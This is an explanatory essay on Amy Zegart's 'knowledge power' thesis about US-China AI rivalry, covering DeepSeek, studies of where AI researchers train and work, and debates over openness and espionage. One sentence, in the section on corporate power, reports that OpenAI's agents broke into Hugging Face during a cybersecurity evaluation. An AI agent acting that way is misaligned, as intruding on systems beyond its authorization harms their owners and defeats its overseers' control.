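# Amy Zegart on US-China competition in AI and emerging technology

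## Why Zegart sees the rivalry as a contest over knowledge

The United States and China are competing to develop and use artificial intelligence, biotechnology and other new technologies, and officials in Washington treat the outcome as a matter of national security. Amy Zegart, an American political scientist at Stanford University, argues that this competition increasingly depends on what a country's people know rather than on what the country owns. She calls this resource "knowledge power," meaning national power that comes from the ability to innovate. It lies in people, research and technology, whereas older kinds of power lay in land, goods or arms. She criticizes the United States for concentrating on keeping technology away from China while neglecting the schools, laboratories and immigration rules that new technology depends on.

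Zegart's interest in China came before her interest in spies. According to Stanford News' *Studying the secret world of spycraft*, she was eleven and living in Kentucky when she saw Deng Xiaoping put on a cowboy hat at a Texas rodeo on the evening news in 1979, and a Taiwanese graduate student nearby then taught her Mandarin. She took a degree in East Asian studies at Harvard, interviewed Chinese dissidents after the Tiananmen massacre, and wrote a doctorate at Stanford on the American national security state under Condoleezza Rice, later secretary of state. In her book *Spying Blind* (2007), she argued that the CIA and FBI failed to stop the September 11 attacks because they still worked as they had during the Cold War, and she counted 23 missed chances to penetrate the plot. According to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Amy Zegart* page, she is now a senior fellow at the Hoover Institution,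 a policy research centre at Stanford, where she leads the Technology Policy Accelerator, and an associate director of the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). She also sits on the board of Kratos, a defence company. She makes much the same argument about China as about September 11, that officials still rely on measures suited to the previous rival.

### Power that a government cannot count

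Zegart set out the theory in "The Crumbling Foundations of American Strength", which *Foreign Affairs* published in 2024 and the Hoover Institution's *Hoover Digest* reprinted in 2025 as "Knowledge Is Power—and It's Portable". She begins with American intelligence officials' mistaken forecast that Russia would quickly defeat Ukraine. They were so sure of this in early 2022 that staff evacuated the embassy in Kyiv. By the usual measures, their confidence was reasonable, since Russia ranked fifth in the world for defence spending in 2021 and Ukraine thirty-sixth. More than two years later the war was at a standstill, and Zegart gives much of the credit to Ukraine's educated population and to a technology sector that could improvise huge numbers of drones.

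The example is suggestive but limited evidence on its own, because Ukraine also had foreign money and time to prepare. The historian Timothy Garton Ash, in the same issue of the *Hoover Digest*, puts Germany's military, economic and humanitarian commitments at €22.1 billion over the first two years of the full-scale war, and Germany was only the second-largest supporter. Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) point to the preparations Ukraine had made since Russia's first invasion in 2014 in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, another Hoover publication.

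Zegart's general claim rests on a distinction between tangible and intangible resources. Tangible resources are those a government can see, measure and mostly control, such as a population it can conscript, territory it can conquer, a navy it can deploy, or oil it can release or hold back. Her examples are the armies, colonies and precious metals of sixteenth-century Spain, the navy and industry of nineteenth-century Britain, and the nuclear arsenals of the Cold War. Intangible resources are knowledge and the technologies built from it, including AI, and they now drive economic growth, scientific discovery and military potential.

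Knowledge, which Zegart calls "the ultimate portable weapon", is hard for a state to control because it spreads by copying. A thief can take an algorithm and leave the original in place, and an embargo works on shipments, whereas a graduate can carry expertise out of the country in their head. Zegart illustrates the point with a 2001 incident in which a Chinese pilot collided with an American spy plane, which came down on Hainan Island. The George W. Bush administration could demand the aircraft back, but no official can demand the return of an algorithm or ask a Chinese bioengineer to give back what they learned as a postdoc in the United States.

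Much of it also sits outside government, in companies and universities. American foreign policy officials have always had to manage domestic interests as well as foreign adversaries, but Zegart thinks the balance has shifted because private decisions now directly determine geopolitical outcomes. Her main example is Elon Musk, who decided whether, where and when Ukraine's forces could communicate over the Starlink satellites he owns. She adds that American chief executives with business in China had met Xi Jinping over the previous year about as often as the secretary of state had. More recently, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Zegart discussed what the break-in reveals about concentrated corporate power in an October 2026 episode of the Freeman Spogli Institute's *World Class* podcast.

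Zegart adds knowledge power to the two older categories of international relations, hard power, which threatens or defeats enemies, and soft power, which attracts others through shared values. She says those two no longer decide a country's success as they once did. She divides knowledge power into the ability to innovate, by producing technological breakthroughs and putting them to use, and the ability to anticipate, which is a job for intelligence agencies. Both require a government to focus on its own capabilities. Hard and soft power work on the behaviour of foreigners, while knowledge power is supposed to keep America and its allies prosperous and secure whatever their rivals do.

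Governments are bad at measuring knowledge power. Zegart writes that the Pentagon employs many people to weigh American forces against those of other countries, but that no federal office has the job of making such comparisons for new technologies. She proposes three rough gauges: how well a country's pupils do at school, where its technical talent gathers, and how healthy its research universities are. Her evidence for the first is mostly about economic growth. In 1960 East Asia was nearly level with sub-Saharan Africa at the bottom of the world's income table, and over the next thirty years it pulled far ahead, in large part, she argues, because of better education. That is a good reason to care about schools, but it shows a poor region catching up, while knowledge power is supposed to capture rich countries inventing new things. Zegart herself has since pursued the second gauge, where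 talent gathers.

Zegart put the thesis more strongly in a talk at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC) on November 11, 2025. According to the abstract, CISAC's *The Unforgiving Hour* (2025), knowledge and innovation have become "the primary sources of national strength". The abstract adds economic scale to military might and natural resources as measures that no longer suffice, and its list of American failings is similar to the 2024 essay's. Stanford News reports that Zegart and Rice are writing a second book together but doesn't give its subject, so it is unclear whether the talk is part of that project.

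### DeepSeek and the race to adopt

Between the essay and the talk, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released two models that Zegart took as confirmation of her view. DeepSeek, founded in 2023, released a general-purpose language model called V3 in December 2024. On January 20, 2025, it released R1, which is built on V3 and works through a problem in steps before it answers. Both are open-weight models, so anyone can download the trained parameters, run them and modify them, although DeepSeek kept its training data secret. They performed nearly as well as the best American systems, reportedly for a fraction of the money and computing power.

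Share prices fell, and Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, told the Senate that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment". Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, are somewhat suspicious of that comparison. In *China’s DeepSeek AI escalates fight to innovate*, a joint opinion piece from the first weeks, Rice and Zegart wrote that few people would have predicted such a model from a little-known startup with a couple of hundred engineers.

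By July Zegart had revised that last point. In a podcast interview for the Hoover Institution (2025), she told the China specialist Elizabeth Economy about a meeting with Stanford computer scientists a couple of weeks after the release. The release had surprised investors and the CIA, but none of the AI faculty, since people in the field had followed DeepSeek for a couple of years.

Zegart then gave four reasons why the episode still mattered. First, the American lead in large language models was not very large, though Washington and probably Beijing had thought it was. Second, DeepSeek's release clarified that "the race is to adopt, not invent". Third, she took the release as a sign that the future belongs to open models and that the secrecy of most American companies is a failing strategy, a case she makes at more length elsewhere. Fourth, the researchers behind it had mostly trained in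 China rather than the United States.

By Zegart's account, DeepSeek invented little and passed no major engineering milestone. Its engineers knew that OpenAI's best model existed, and they reproduced its performance with less money and fewer chips. If followers can do that routinely, being first gives only a brief advantage, and whoever makes the systems that the rest of the world builds on gains more. Cheap or free models have an obvious appeal for that purpose, especially in poorer countries. Zegart worried that American companies were so intent on beating one another to the next model that they would lose the contest for adoption to Chinese competitors.

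Zegart's claim that DeepSeek matched OpenAI without access to anything OpenAI had done is less certain than she first suggested. Later in the same conversation, she acknowledged the suspicion that DeepSeek had trained on data from American models. If DeepSeek did train on those models' outputs, a practice called distillation, its low costs depended partly on American companies' spending.

A broader fear underlies the four reasons. Zegart worries that China might gain an advantage from some technology before the United States has seen it coming, and that the United States might then be unable to catch up. She calls this "strategic technical surprise" and described DeepSeek as a near miss. Langan Riekhof and Lin have since defined a strategic technological surprise as one that unexpectedly invalidates core planning assumptions, alters a strategic domain and so requires a major response. They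 count DeepSeek as an example because it overturned the assumption that China could not produce globally competitive AI at scale.

They also concede that whether a surprise is strategic is "a somewhat discretionary decision", since it depends in part on how policymakers react. That concession matters a good deal for DeepSeek, because the company published its work and specialists near Silicon Valley had been reading it. Knowledge that was common in computer science departments did not reach the government. This failure fits Zegart's second element, anticipation, better than it fits a story about Chinese invention.

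### How the claim looks in late 2026

The American lead at the frontier has narrowed but not closed. In January 2026, the political scientist Colin Kahl wrote in his *Foreign Affairs* essay *The Myth of the AI Race* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were still clearly ahead at the cutting edge, particularly in reasoning and using software tools, but that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI were catching up. For drafting text, translating documents, writing routine code or answering customers, he judged the difference between the best American and Chinese models already marginal. At the end of the year, the strongest public models still came from those three American companies, and the best open-weight models were Chinese and some months behind.

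This supports about half of what Zegart said. Where the gap between models is small, price and convenience should decide which one people choose, and her reasoning about adoption applies. But nearly two years after R1, the followers are still behind, and a lead of some months is worth having for the hardest tasks. Zegart seems to accept this. On *World Class* in October 2026, she warned of a "technological Pearl Harbor", in which a competitor like China leapfrogs the United States. That would be a victory in the race to invent, and most of the basic research she wants to expand greatly serves that race too. Her position is more consistent if "adopt, not invent" means that adoption is the neglected race, not the only one.

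The evidence on who has adopted Chinese models is thinner. Zegart told Economy that university researchers were turning to these models because they could open them up and experiment. That is plausible, but she gave no count of users, and academic computer scientists are a small and unusual market. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, whom Economy interviewed for the Hoover Institution's *The US-China AI Race* (2026), distinguishes the race for frontier capabilities from the races to spread AI through the domestic economy and to spread it abroad. He and Economy discussed why China may not be as far ahead in adoption as many people assume. Zegart's 2025 argument was about the spread of AI abroad, so a Chinese lead in using AI at home, if there is one, would not prove her point.

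### Kahl's objection

Kahl, a former under secretary of defense for policy, directs the Freeman Spogli Institute, where Zegart is a senior fellow, and hosts the podcast on which she appeared. He disputes Washington's description of the rivalry as a single race to be won. The Trump administration called its July 2025 action plan "Winning the AI Race". Two months earlier, the president's AI adviser, David Sacks, had cited the need to win that race as a reason to sell advanced chips to the Gulf states, a remark that opens Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race*. Kahl argues that the two countries are competing in several areas at once, including the most advanced models, computing infrastructure, the global spread of their technologies and standards, and the use of AI in robots, factories, vehicles and weapons. A lead in one area does not automatically carry over to the others. He therefore expects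 neither side to win outright, and thinks the most likely result is "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", in which the United States leads in advanced AI services while China gains in cheap exported models and in machines. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes a similar picture and attributes it partly to constraints on the industry and Beijing's own priorities, which have pushed Chinese developers toward other kinds of progress.

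Zegart's view already allows for much of this. She asked "what's the race?" before Kahl's essay appeared, and her split between inventing and adopting corresponds to two of his four domains. But she then picked one race as the real one and kept the idea that somebody will lose it. Her 2024 essay is closer to Kahl on this point than her 2025 interview, because a country that aims to thrive whatever China does doesn't need a finish line.

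Computing power is a harder problem for Zegart's theory. Kahl regards it as the most significant American advantage, larger than the lead in models. US firms control roughly 70 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, and Chinese firms control around ten percent. Chips and data centres are tangible in Zegart's sense. A government can count them and decide who gets them, as President Trump did in December 2025 when he agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, the company's second most powerful AI chip. If computing power is the main American advantage, the older, tangible kind of power matters more in AI than her theory suggests.

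Zegart considers hardware important, but she treats computing power as something researchers need in order to produce knowledge, and has less to say about it as a source of power that a state can ration. In the 2024 essay she called it the missing piece of national security infrastructure and compared it to the interstate highways and the strategic oil reserve. In 2025 she named talent and compute as the two most important enablers of AI research. Her latest remarks move somewhat closer to treating hardware as a source of state power. In the October 2026 conversation with Kahl she argued, with drones and dwindling stocks of American interceptors in mind, that the factory that makes the spears may become a more credible signal of a nation's resolve than the tip of the spear.

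## Where AI researchers train and work: the DeepSeek studies and the talent report

Zegart's claim that DeepSeek's researchers had mostly trained in China comes from research she did with Emerson Johnston, then a master's student at Stanford. Three months after R1's release, their paper *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) traced the careers of the people who wrote the company's first five technical papers. Zegart and Johnston concluded that China can now produce first-rate AI researchers by itself, and that the United States trains others who then go home, a pattern called reverse brain drain. Their data support the first conclusion fairly well but the second poorly.

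### The authors of five papers

The five papers list 223 people. Zegart and Johnston looked them up in OpenAlex, a catalogue of research publications run by a nonprofit, and found profiles for 211. The profiles included institutional affiliations for 201 people, which Zegart and Johnston arranged by year into career histories. The list includes some people who aren't scientists, since the V3 paper credits 30 data annotators and 17 people from business and compliance.

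Of the 201, 111 had only ever had Chinese affiliations, and all but four had at least one. Only 49 had ever had an American one. For 31 of the 49 it lasted a single year, for nine it lasted two to four years, and for the other nine, five years or more. The 49 took these paths:

| Path | Researchers |
|---|---|
| Began in China, went abroad (including to the US), returned to China | 19 |
| Began in the US, ended in China | 11 |
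| Went from China to the US and stayed | 7 |
| Moved between the two countries several times | 6 |
| Began in the US, went elsewhere, ended in the US | 2 |
| Other | 4 |

In a summary of *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Johnston and Zegart write that nearly 70 percent of the 49 now work in China. They argue that American institutions have become stepping stones and that "those who are trained here are not retained."

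The study also disputes press accounts that describe DeepSeek's staff as young and untested. It compares their citations with those of the 265 people listed on the o1 system card, OpenAI's document on how it tested that reasoning model. It identifies a "Key Team" of 31 people who worked on all five DeepSeek papers.

| Group | Mean citations | Median citations | Median h-index |
|---|---|---|---|
| All DeepSeek authors (211) | 1,059 | 249 | 7 |
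| DeepSeek Key Team (31) | 1,554 | 501 | 10 |
| OpenAI o1 authors (265) | 4,403 | 338 | 6 |

An h-index of 7 means that seven of a person's works have at least seven citations each. A few highly cited scientists can greatly raise a group's mean citation count but barely change its median, the figure for the person in the middle. For example, a single author with 100,000 citations would add almost 380 to the mean of a group of 265. OpenAI's mean is thirteen times its median, while DeepSeek's is about four times. Zegart and Johnston infer from this that experience is spread more evenly at DeepSeek.

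That is a reasonable inference about spread. But they also suggest that many of DeepSeek's central contributors were better published and more consistently cited than OpenAI's researchers, based on a comparison of DeepSeek's 31 most regular authors with everyone on OpenAI's list. Across the full groups, OpenAI has higher mean and median citations, while DeepSeek's median h-index is one point higher. The figures suggest that DeepSeek's authors weren't novices, provided that the catalogue profiles belong to the right people.

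### Why DeepSeek's staff cannot show who leaves America

Zegart and Johnston studied people who had chosen to work for a Chinese company and looked at where they had been before. This can't show whether the United States keeps the researchers it trains, which would require following those researchers to see where they go.

Suppose, for example, that American universities train 1,000 Chinese AI researchers, of whom 900 stay and 100 go home. A Chinese company hires 20 of the 100, along with 80 people who never left China. Everyone on its staff who trained in America has returned, so judging by its staff, the return rate looks like 100 percent, although the true rate is 10 percent. If 500 of the 1,000 had gone home instead, the company could have hired the same 20 people, and its staff list would look the same.

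Studies that start with researchers in the United States find that most of them stay. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang 2025) revisits a sample of 675 authors from the 2019 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of these, 100 had earned their first degree in China and were working or studying at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were in other countries. With only 100 people, the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way, and the sample does not cover students who arrived after 2019. Still, the 87 percent stay rate is close to the roughly 90 percent that Sheehan and Zhuang give as the historical norm for Chinese PhD graduates, even though those six years included the pandemic, visa restrictions and considerable official suspicion.

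More people leave over longer periods. In *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave*, Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues (2025) linked American science and engineering doctorates since 1980 to their holders' later publications. About 10 percent of graduates who were still publishing had left the country within five years and 25 percent within fifteen. Among those whose dissertations dealt with AI, between 20 and 30 percent had left within fifteen years. These rates include Americans. Foreign citizens make up a little under half of the graduates, so if nearly all who leave are foreign, about half of the foreign graduates have left after fifteen years. That is a much larger loss than Sheehan and Zhuang's figure suggests, but it is not new, since the rates have been stable for decades.

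Shvadron and colleagues also give reason to doubt that returning researchers are what Zegart and Johnston call "a one-way knowledge transfer." American patent holders make about 70 percent of the patent citations to work that scientists published before leaving the United States, and 50 percent of the citations to work they published afterwards. The destination country's share rises from about 2 percent to 10 percent. Patents are an imperfect guide to AI because much of the useful know-how is never patented, but the United States evidently keeps using the work of scientists who have left.

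A better argument for Zegart's worry is that China may need only a few of these people. The ten who went to China in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample include two startup founders, two leaders at large technology companies and five professors at top universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and started Moonshot AI in 2023. Some American startups now build on its Kimi models. In another prominent move, KrASIA reports, Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for the Chinese company Tencent. In the invented example, too, 20 returnees were enough for the company. A country can keep nine in ten of its foreign researchers and still help to staff a rival's best laboratories. But the importance of a few individuals doesn't show that America has a general problem retaining researchers.

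### Matching names to careers

Both the career paths and the citation counts depend on matching 211 names to the right catalogue profiles. Many Chinese researchers share a name once it is written in Latin letters, so the catalogue may merge several people's papers into one profile, or the person searching it may pick a namesake. Zegart and Johnston don't describe any check for namesakes. Shvadron and colleagues say that shared names long limited research on scientists' careers to samples small enough to link by hand. They trained a matching model on career histories that scientists had entered themselves, and tested its accuracy across ethnic groups.

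Zegart and Johnston's results give some cause for concern, because bad matching could also produce a long list of institutions with only a few authors at each. Their table has 65 American institutions in 26 states, none with more than three DeepSeek authors. The list includes Boston Children's Hospital, a cancer centre in Houston, Pfizer, a fuel-cell company and Zero to Three, a charity for very young children. Zegart and Johnston think the researchers had engaged with a wide cross-section of American science, and that no single university could see the scale of the exchange. That may be partly right, since hospitals and drug companies do employ people who work on AI.

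Other entries are harder to explain as breadth. The study counts Peiyi Wang and Bingxuan Wang, whose names are on all five DeepSeek papers, among the seven who moved from China to the United States and stayed. It lists Boston College as a current affiliation for Peiyi Wang. Dejian Yang, a core contributor to R1, appears to have gone from China to Pharmaron, a drug-research firm, in Britain and then to a university in Sydney. People sometimes write papers for a Chinese company from abroad, and catalogue entries can be out of date. But DeepSeek's authors worked for or with the company, so one would expect almost all of those with American experience to have ended up in China. The study finds only about 70 percent there, which is a reason to suspect the matching.

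Two of the study's well-known examples may be cases of mistaken identity. The study lists Minghua Zhang as spending more than a decade at the State University of New York and Stony Brook University, and Wenfeng Liang, the name of DeepSeek's founder, as moving repeatedly between China and the United States. Either record could belong to someone else with the same name, because the study's only evidence is the catalogue entries, which can't establish who the two people are.

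Merged profiles could also explain why the 49 authors with American affiliations average about 2,200 citations, twice the average for the whole group. Zegart and Johnston conclude that these authors are among DeepSeek's most accomplished people. But a profile that combines three people will tend to have more papers, citations and institutions than a profile of one, so merging would make citations and foreign experience rise together even if the two were unrelated. The nine authors with the longest American careers make up 4 percent of the group and hold about 18 percent of its citations, so a few mistakes in their profiles would change the averages a good deal.

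The finding about home-grown talent is more robust. Merging two people's profiles adds institutions to a record and makes a person look more travelled, so the true share who never left China could be higher than 55 percent. Other errors would make the share look too high. A master's degree in California that led to no publication would probably not appear in a catalogue of publications, and a returnee could be matched to a namesake who stayed in China. Still, only a great many such errors would overturn the conclusion that most of DeepSeek's authors came up through Chinese institutions.

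### The update of June 2026

In June 2026, Johnston and Zegart extended the analysis to the papers on DeepSeek's V3.2 and V4 models, which brought the total to seven papers and 356 authors. According to the Hoover Institution's summary, 145 of the 271 authors with known affiliations, or 53.5 percent, had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Of the internationally mobile authors, 70.3 percent had ended up in China.

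According to the summary, most of the earlier findings are now stronger, but two weakened slightly. The share with purely Chinese careers fell from 55.2 percent, and the share with some American affiliation rose from 24 percent to about 30 percent, or 80 people. Median citations for the whole group rose sharply, from 249 to 681. Part of that increase, as acknowledged in the summary, reflects how quickly other researchers cited DeepSeek's own 2025 work, so the new count measures the company's later fame as well as the experience its staff brought.

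The summary says the update used a stricter inclusion criterion. A rule about which authors to include doesn't by itself ensure that each is matched to the right profile, though it might help if it excluded doubtful matches. The share of authors with known affiliations fell from 90 percent to 76 percent, which could mean that it did, or equally that many of the new authors are junior and have published little.

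The matching problem seems to remain in the update's data on the Key Team. The team again has 31 members, who should be the same people, because anyone who worked on all seven papers must have worked on the first five. The 2025 study listed 14 of them as having purely Chinese careers, but the update lists only ten. Four engineers are unlikely to have acquired foreign careers in little more than a year while also writing DeepSeek's papers, so revised catalogue records are a likelier explanation. The team's median citation count also differs between the two accounts of the earlier period, from 501 in the 2025 study to "roughly 700" in the update.

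The update adds that the length of a researcher's stay in the United States didn't predict whether they returned. Only 13 people had spent five years or more there, and all of them had gone on to write papers for DeepSeek, so the data can show little about what makes people stay in America. The summary distinguishes between a retention problem for the United States and a problem of "independence," meaning that China now produces frontier researchers who never pass through American institutions. The objections to the study don't undermine the evidence for independence, but establishing a retention problem would require data from outside DeepSeek.

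### Counting the whole field

Zegart and Johnston followed the DeepSeek studies with the Hoover Institution's *The 2026 US Talent Report*, published in late September 2026. It assesses how well the United States develops, attracts and keeps people in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The report warns that American advantages over China are narrowing rapidly, and calls talent one of the least systematically measured parts of the competition. A national assessment is a better place to start than a list of DeepSeek authors because it can include people who stayed in the United States.

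The Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, from the same week, covers AI in particular. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of Carnegie China studied more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors with papers at NeurIPS in 2025 and found that 41 percent of these elite researchers worked in China and 34 percent in the United States. In 2022 the United States had led by 46 percent to 27. According to Stan (2026), *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*, the career histories came from OpenReview, the platform through which authors submit their papers. Researchers enter their own histories there, so people who share a name should be confused with each other much less often than in OpenAlex.

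A conference count misses people whose employers discourage publication. Most leading American AI companies are secretive about their work, so the count may understate the American share. Ma and Yang also used a much larger sample than the small random one they used in 2022. Neither point seems likely to explain a swing this large.

Most of China's gain came from people who had started there. Ma and Yang count a researcher as Chinese in origin if their first degree is from China. Such people rose from 46 percent of the elite group in 2022 to 57 percent in 2025, and the proportion of them working in China rose from 57 percent to 69. Multiplying the two figures for each year gives Chinese-origin researchers working in China as a share of the whole group, about 26 percent in 2022 and 39 percent in 2025. If the proportion working in China had not changed, the second figure would have been about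 32 percent. Roughly half of the increase therefore comes from China producing more researchers, and half from more of them working there. (City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* cites a somewhat lower figure from The Economist, which says that half of the presenters at the 2025 conference had begun their careers in China, up from 29 percent in 2019.)

Ma and Yang attribute the higher proportion of researchers working in China mainly to people staying there, because Chinese AI companies offer more jobs and American visas are harder to get. If they are right, the United States is losing more researchers before they arrive than after it has trained them. Sheehan and Zhuang suspected the same in 2025. This explanation fits Zegart's argument about home-grown Chinese talent well but gives little support to the claim about reverse brain drain.

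China has had much less success recruiting foreigners. The 41 percent of elite researchers who work there include about 39 percentage points with Chinese first degrees and roughly two with first degrees from elsewhere. *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), an October 2026 New York Times report carried by The Straits Times, says that over the past two years China has introduced a visa for scientists and offered lucrative research grants, while the Trump administration has made it harder for companies to hire foreign researchers. Even so, according to the report, for every 30 Chinese researchers doing AI work in the United States in 2025, only one person had moved the other way.

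The Carnegie Endowment figures group researchers by where they took their first degree, so the ratio is 30 researchers of Chinese origin in the United States for each one of American origin in China. It doesn't count Chinese researchers who returned home. Some coverage has misread it, including IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026), which says that one researcher moved from the United States to China for every 30 Chinese researchers in America, which could include returnees. The ratio also partly reflects the sizes of the two groups, because the sample has more than four times as many people of Chinese origin as of American origin. Allowing for that, a Chinese-origin researcher is about seven times as likely to work in the United States as an American-origin researcher is to work in China. The raw ratio has narrowed from 46 to one in 2022.

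Ma and Yang's figures for net migration, a gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States and a loss of 1,729 for China, need similar care. They match the difference between how many people in the sample work in each country and how many took their first degree there, so they reflect decades of movement. A country can have a large surplus of this kind for years after new arrivals have slowed, which may be happening in the United States now. Fortune (2026) reports Stanford's finding that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States has dropped 89 percent since 2017, with an 80 percent decline in the past year, although more still enter than leave.

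## Open research, secrecy and Chinese espionage

Knowledge crosses borders through publication and theft, as well as when researchers move. Zegart once leaned toward having the United States do more to slow the spread of AI knowledge, an approach she described as "pausing, protecting." In a July 2025 interview for the Hoover Institution, she told Elizabeth Economy that DeepSeek's releases had persuaded her that this was "a misguided strategy."

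### Why Zegart gave up on secrecy

Zegart argues that secrecy gains the United States little time because AI is harder to contain than nuclear weapons. A government can lock up nuclear material, but AI spreads by nature, and engineers can take much of the skill needed to build it to new jobs or countries. If rivals will get the technology anyway, she reasons, the United States should move faster, stay ahead and use its lead to set standards and norms. She also appeals to the American tradition of open research, in which universities publish because they believe it speeds up discovery. Yet American AI companies now forbid their staff to discuss their work, while Chinese companies publish theirs.

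Economy asked whether a mix of open and closed companies might be good enough, and whether the country should protect its intellectual property. Zegart accepted two concerns as legitimate: a company can't recall an open-weight model that turns out to be dangerous, and a free release gives away technology that its owner might otherwise protect, as with a patent. She didn't propose a remedy for either, and replied that the technology will get out whatever anyone does.

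Zegart believed well before DeepSeek that technology spreads. In *I Spy a Problem* (2023), a chapter on intelligence reform, she wrote that today's technologies are "born open, not classified," whereas nuclear technology was born secret and stayed that way. On *Espionage threats, tech, and algorithms* (2022), a podcast from IQT, which invests in technology for American intelligence agencies, she said that trying to beat China in every technology was bound to fail. She and the Stanford physicist Herb Lin were sorting technologies into those where the United States must win, those where it could safely come second, and those where it might tempt China into wasting its effort. DeepSeek seems to have changed her estimate of how fast technology spreads.

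Zegart's argument shows that secrecy can't last, but not that it's useless. How long it lasts matters a good deal. Fortune reported in June 2026 that DeepSeek put itself three to six months behind the best models. That is a short lead for a company selling a writing assistant. But if a new model can find serious flaws in widely used software, a few months may be enough for defenders to fix many of them before everyone has the model.

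It also conflates publishing research with releasing a model's weights. Securing files won't stop engineers from leaving with what they know, so if the skill is mostly in people's heads, the natural policy is to attract and keep those people. It doesn't follow that a company should give away the files, which it can guard much better than ideas.

The university tradition of open research doesn't settle what companies should do either. In *Addressing the China Challenge for American Universities*, Rory Truex (2020) traces the official policy to a 1985 Reagan administration directive, issued after Eastern bloc countries had gathered intelligence at American laboratories. Under the directive, research that scientists would ordinarily publish stays unrestricted where possible. But the directive distinguishes such research from proprietary research and product development, which is where a commercial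 AI model belongs.

### How knowledge leaves without permission

Zegart favors openness while recognizing that China steals technology. In the 2023 chapter she wrote that China had stolen its way to technological advantage "one hack at a time," and she repeated then-FBI director Christopher Wray's description of the losses as one of the greatest transfers of wealth in history. On the IQT podcast she said China had been robbing the United States blind for years, and added that American agencies don't spy on behalf of particular companies. A Hoover Institution podcast about her 2022 book *Spies, Lies, and Algorithms* covered China's pervasive spying and American failures to counter it.

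These remarks are brief, and the more specific ones concern hacking, not universities. She came closer to the subject in 2025, when she told Economy she didn't know whether DeepSeek's authors had deliberately spread themselves across so many American institutions. There are doubts about how the study matched names to careers, so the pattern may not be real.

*From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), a report by the Washington think tank ITIF, describes theft by employees and technology transfer disguised as collaboration, as well as hacking. ITIF considers theft by insiders the most damaging route because they already have access. In 2011, the Chinese wind-turbine maker Sinovel obtained American Superconductor's control software through one of that company's engineers, and American Superconductor lost hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue and share value.

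Recruitment often comes before insider theft, but it doesn't always involve theft. Chinese talent programmes such as Thousand Talents offer money and posts to scientists and engineers abroad. Accepting an offer can be legal, and problems often arise when a researcher hides it from an American employer or funder. ITIF says these programmes have used engineers inside American firms to obtain trade secrets, and that Chinese subsidiaries and consulting fronts recruit Americans for the same purpose.

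Much of this collection is legal. Academic scientists publish their results, share data and code, circulate early drafts, and admit students and conference guests regardless of citizenship. Truex argues that shutting out the citizens of one country would mean restricting admissions, vetting audiences and withholding papers, which would be illegal, harmful to American science, or both.

One of Truex's examples shows how hard it can be to tell legal collection from theft. Ruopeng Liu trained at Duke University under David Smith, whose work on materials that bend light and other waves had some military funding. Liu brought two Chinese colleagues to the laboratory, and they photographed projects while Smith was away. Liu later reproduced Smith's "invisibility cloak" in China and built a technology company there, which Truex says was worth $6 billion by 2020. Liu denies any wrongdoing and says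 the work was fundamental research. A Hoover Institution report on Chinese influence treats collection as illegitimate when it involves coercion, misappropriation, theft or espionage, and notes that the Chinese government doesn't explicitly direct all of it.

Zegart's argument works best for the collection of open research, since nobody needs to steal a published result. It doesn't justify tolerating the hacking of unpublished designs, and a country can publish its basic science while guarding company secrets much more carefully. The United States may be guarding those secrets badly. According to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026), former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology. ITIF thinks shifting priorities at the FBI and the Department of Homeland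 Security have made the problem worse.

### The Stanford investigation

Stanford, Zegart's university, has had a public argument about open research and Chinese espionage. On May 7, 2025, The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, published *Uncovering Chinese Academic Espionage at Stanford*, an investigation by Elsa Johnson and Garret Molloy. They interviewed more than a dozen professors, students and China specialists, most of them anonymously, and concluded that there were Chinese spies at Stanford.

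Their most detailed case concerns someone using the name Charles Chen who posed online as a Stanford student for years. Chen contacted several students, nearly all of them women who researched China. He urged one to visit Beijing, offered to pay, and advised a stay of 24 to 144 hours to avoid visa scrutiny. The article calls Chen an agent of the Chinese Communist Party in its first sentence, but later reports only that experts thought he was "likely" working for China's Ministry of State Security. Because Chen approached mainly students who researched China, the episode looks more like an attempt to recruit or gather political intelligence than to steal technology.

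The article's larger claim is that ordinary Chinese students pass on research methods, software and laboratory routines. One anonymous expert told the reporters that "a select number" of Stanford's roughly 1,129 Chinese students report to the party, a phrase too vague to show how many do. The article also says that a 2017 Chinese law gives students no choice but to comply, yet it quotes another expert who says some resist by handing over the bare minimum.

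The article's account of the China Scholarship Council is better supported. The council, a state body, funds an estimated 15 percent of Chinese students at American universities. Researchers at Georgetown University examined translated copies of its agreements and found that students must follow objectives set by the state when they apply for research positions. The only prosecution in the article is from 2020, when the US government charged a Stanford researcher with hiding her links to the Chinese military to get a visa. The article doesn't mention that prosecutors dropped the case in 2021.

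In March 2026 Johnson told a House committee that Chen had also contacted her, in her first year at Stanford, which the article had not disclosed. *Stanford Student Claims Chinese Communist Party Spies Targeted Her* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that the FBI privately told her of concerns about surveillance linked to China but has made no public statement about the case. Her testimony makes the Chen episode more credible, since a named person has now described it, but it doesn't make the claims about other students more credible.

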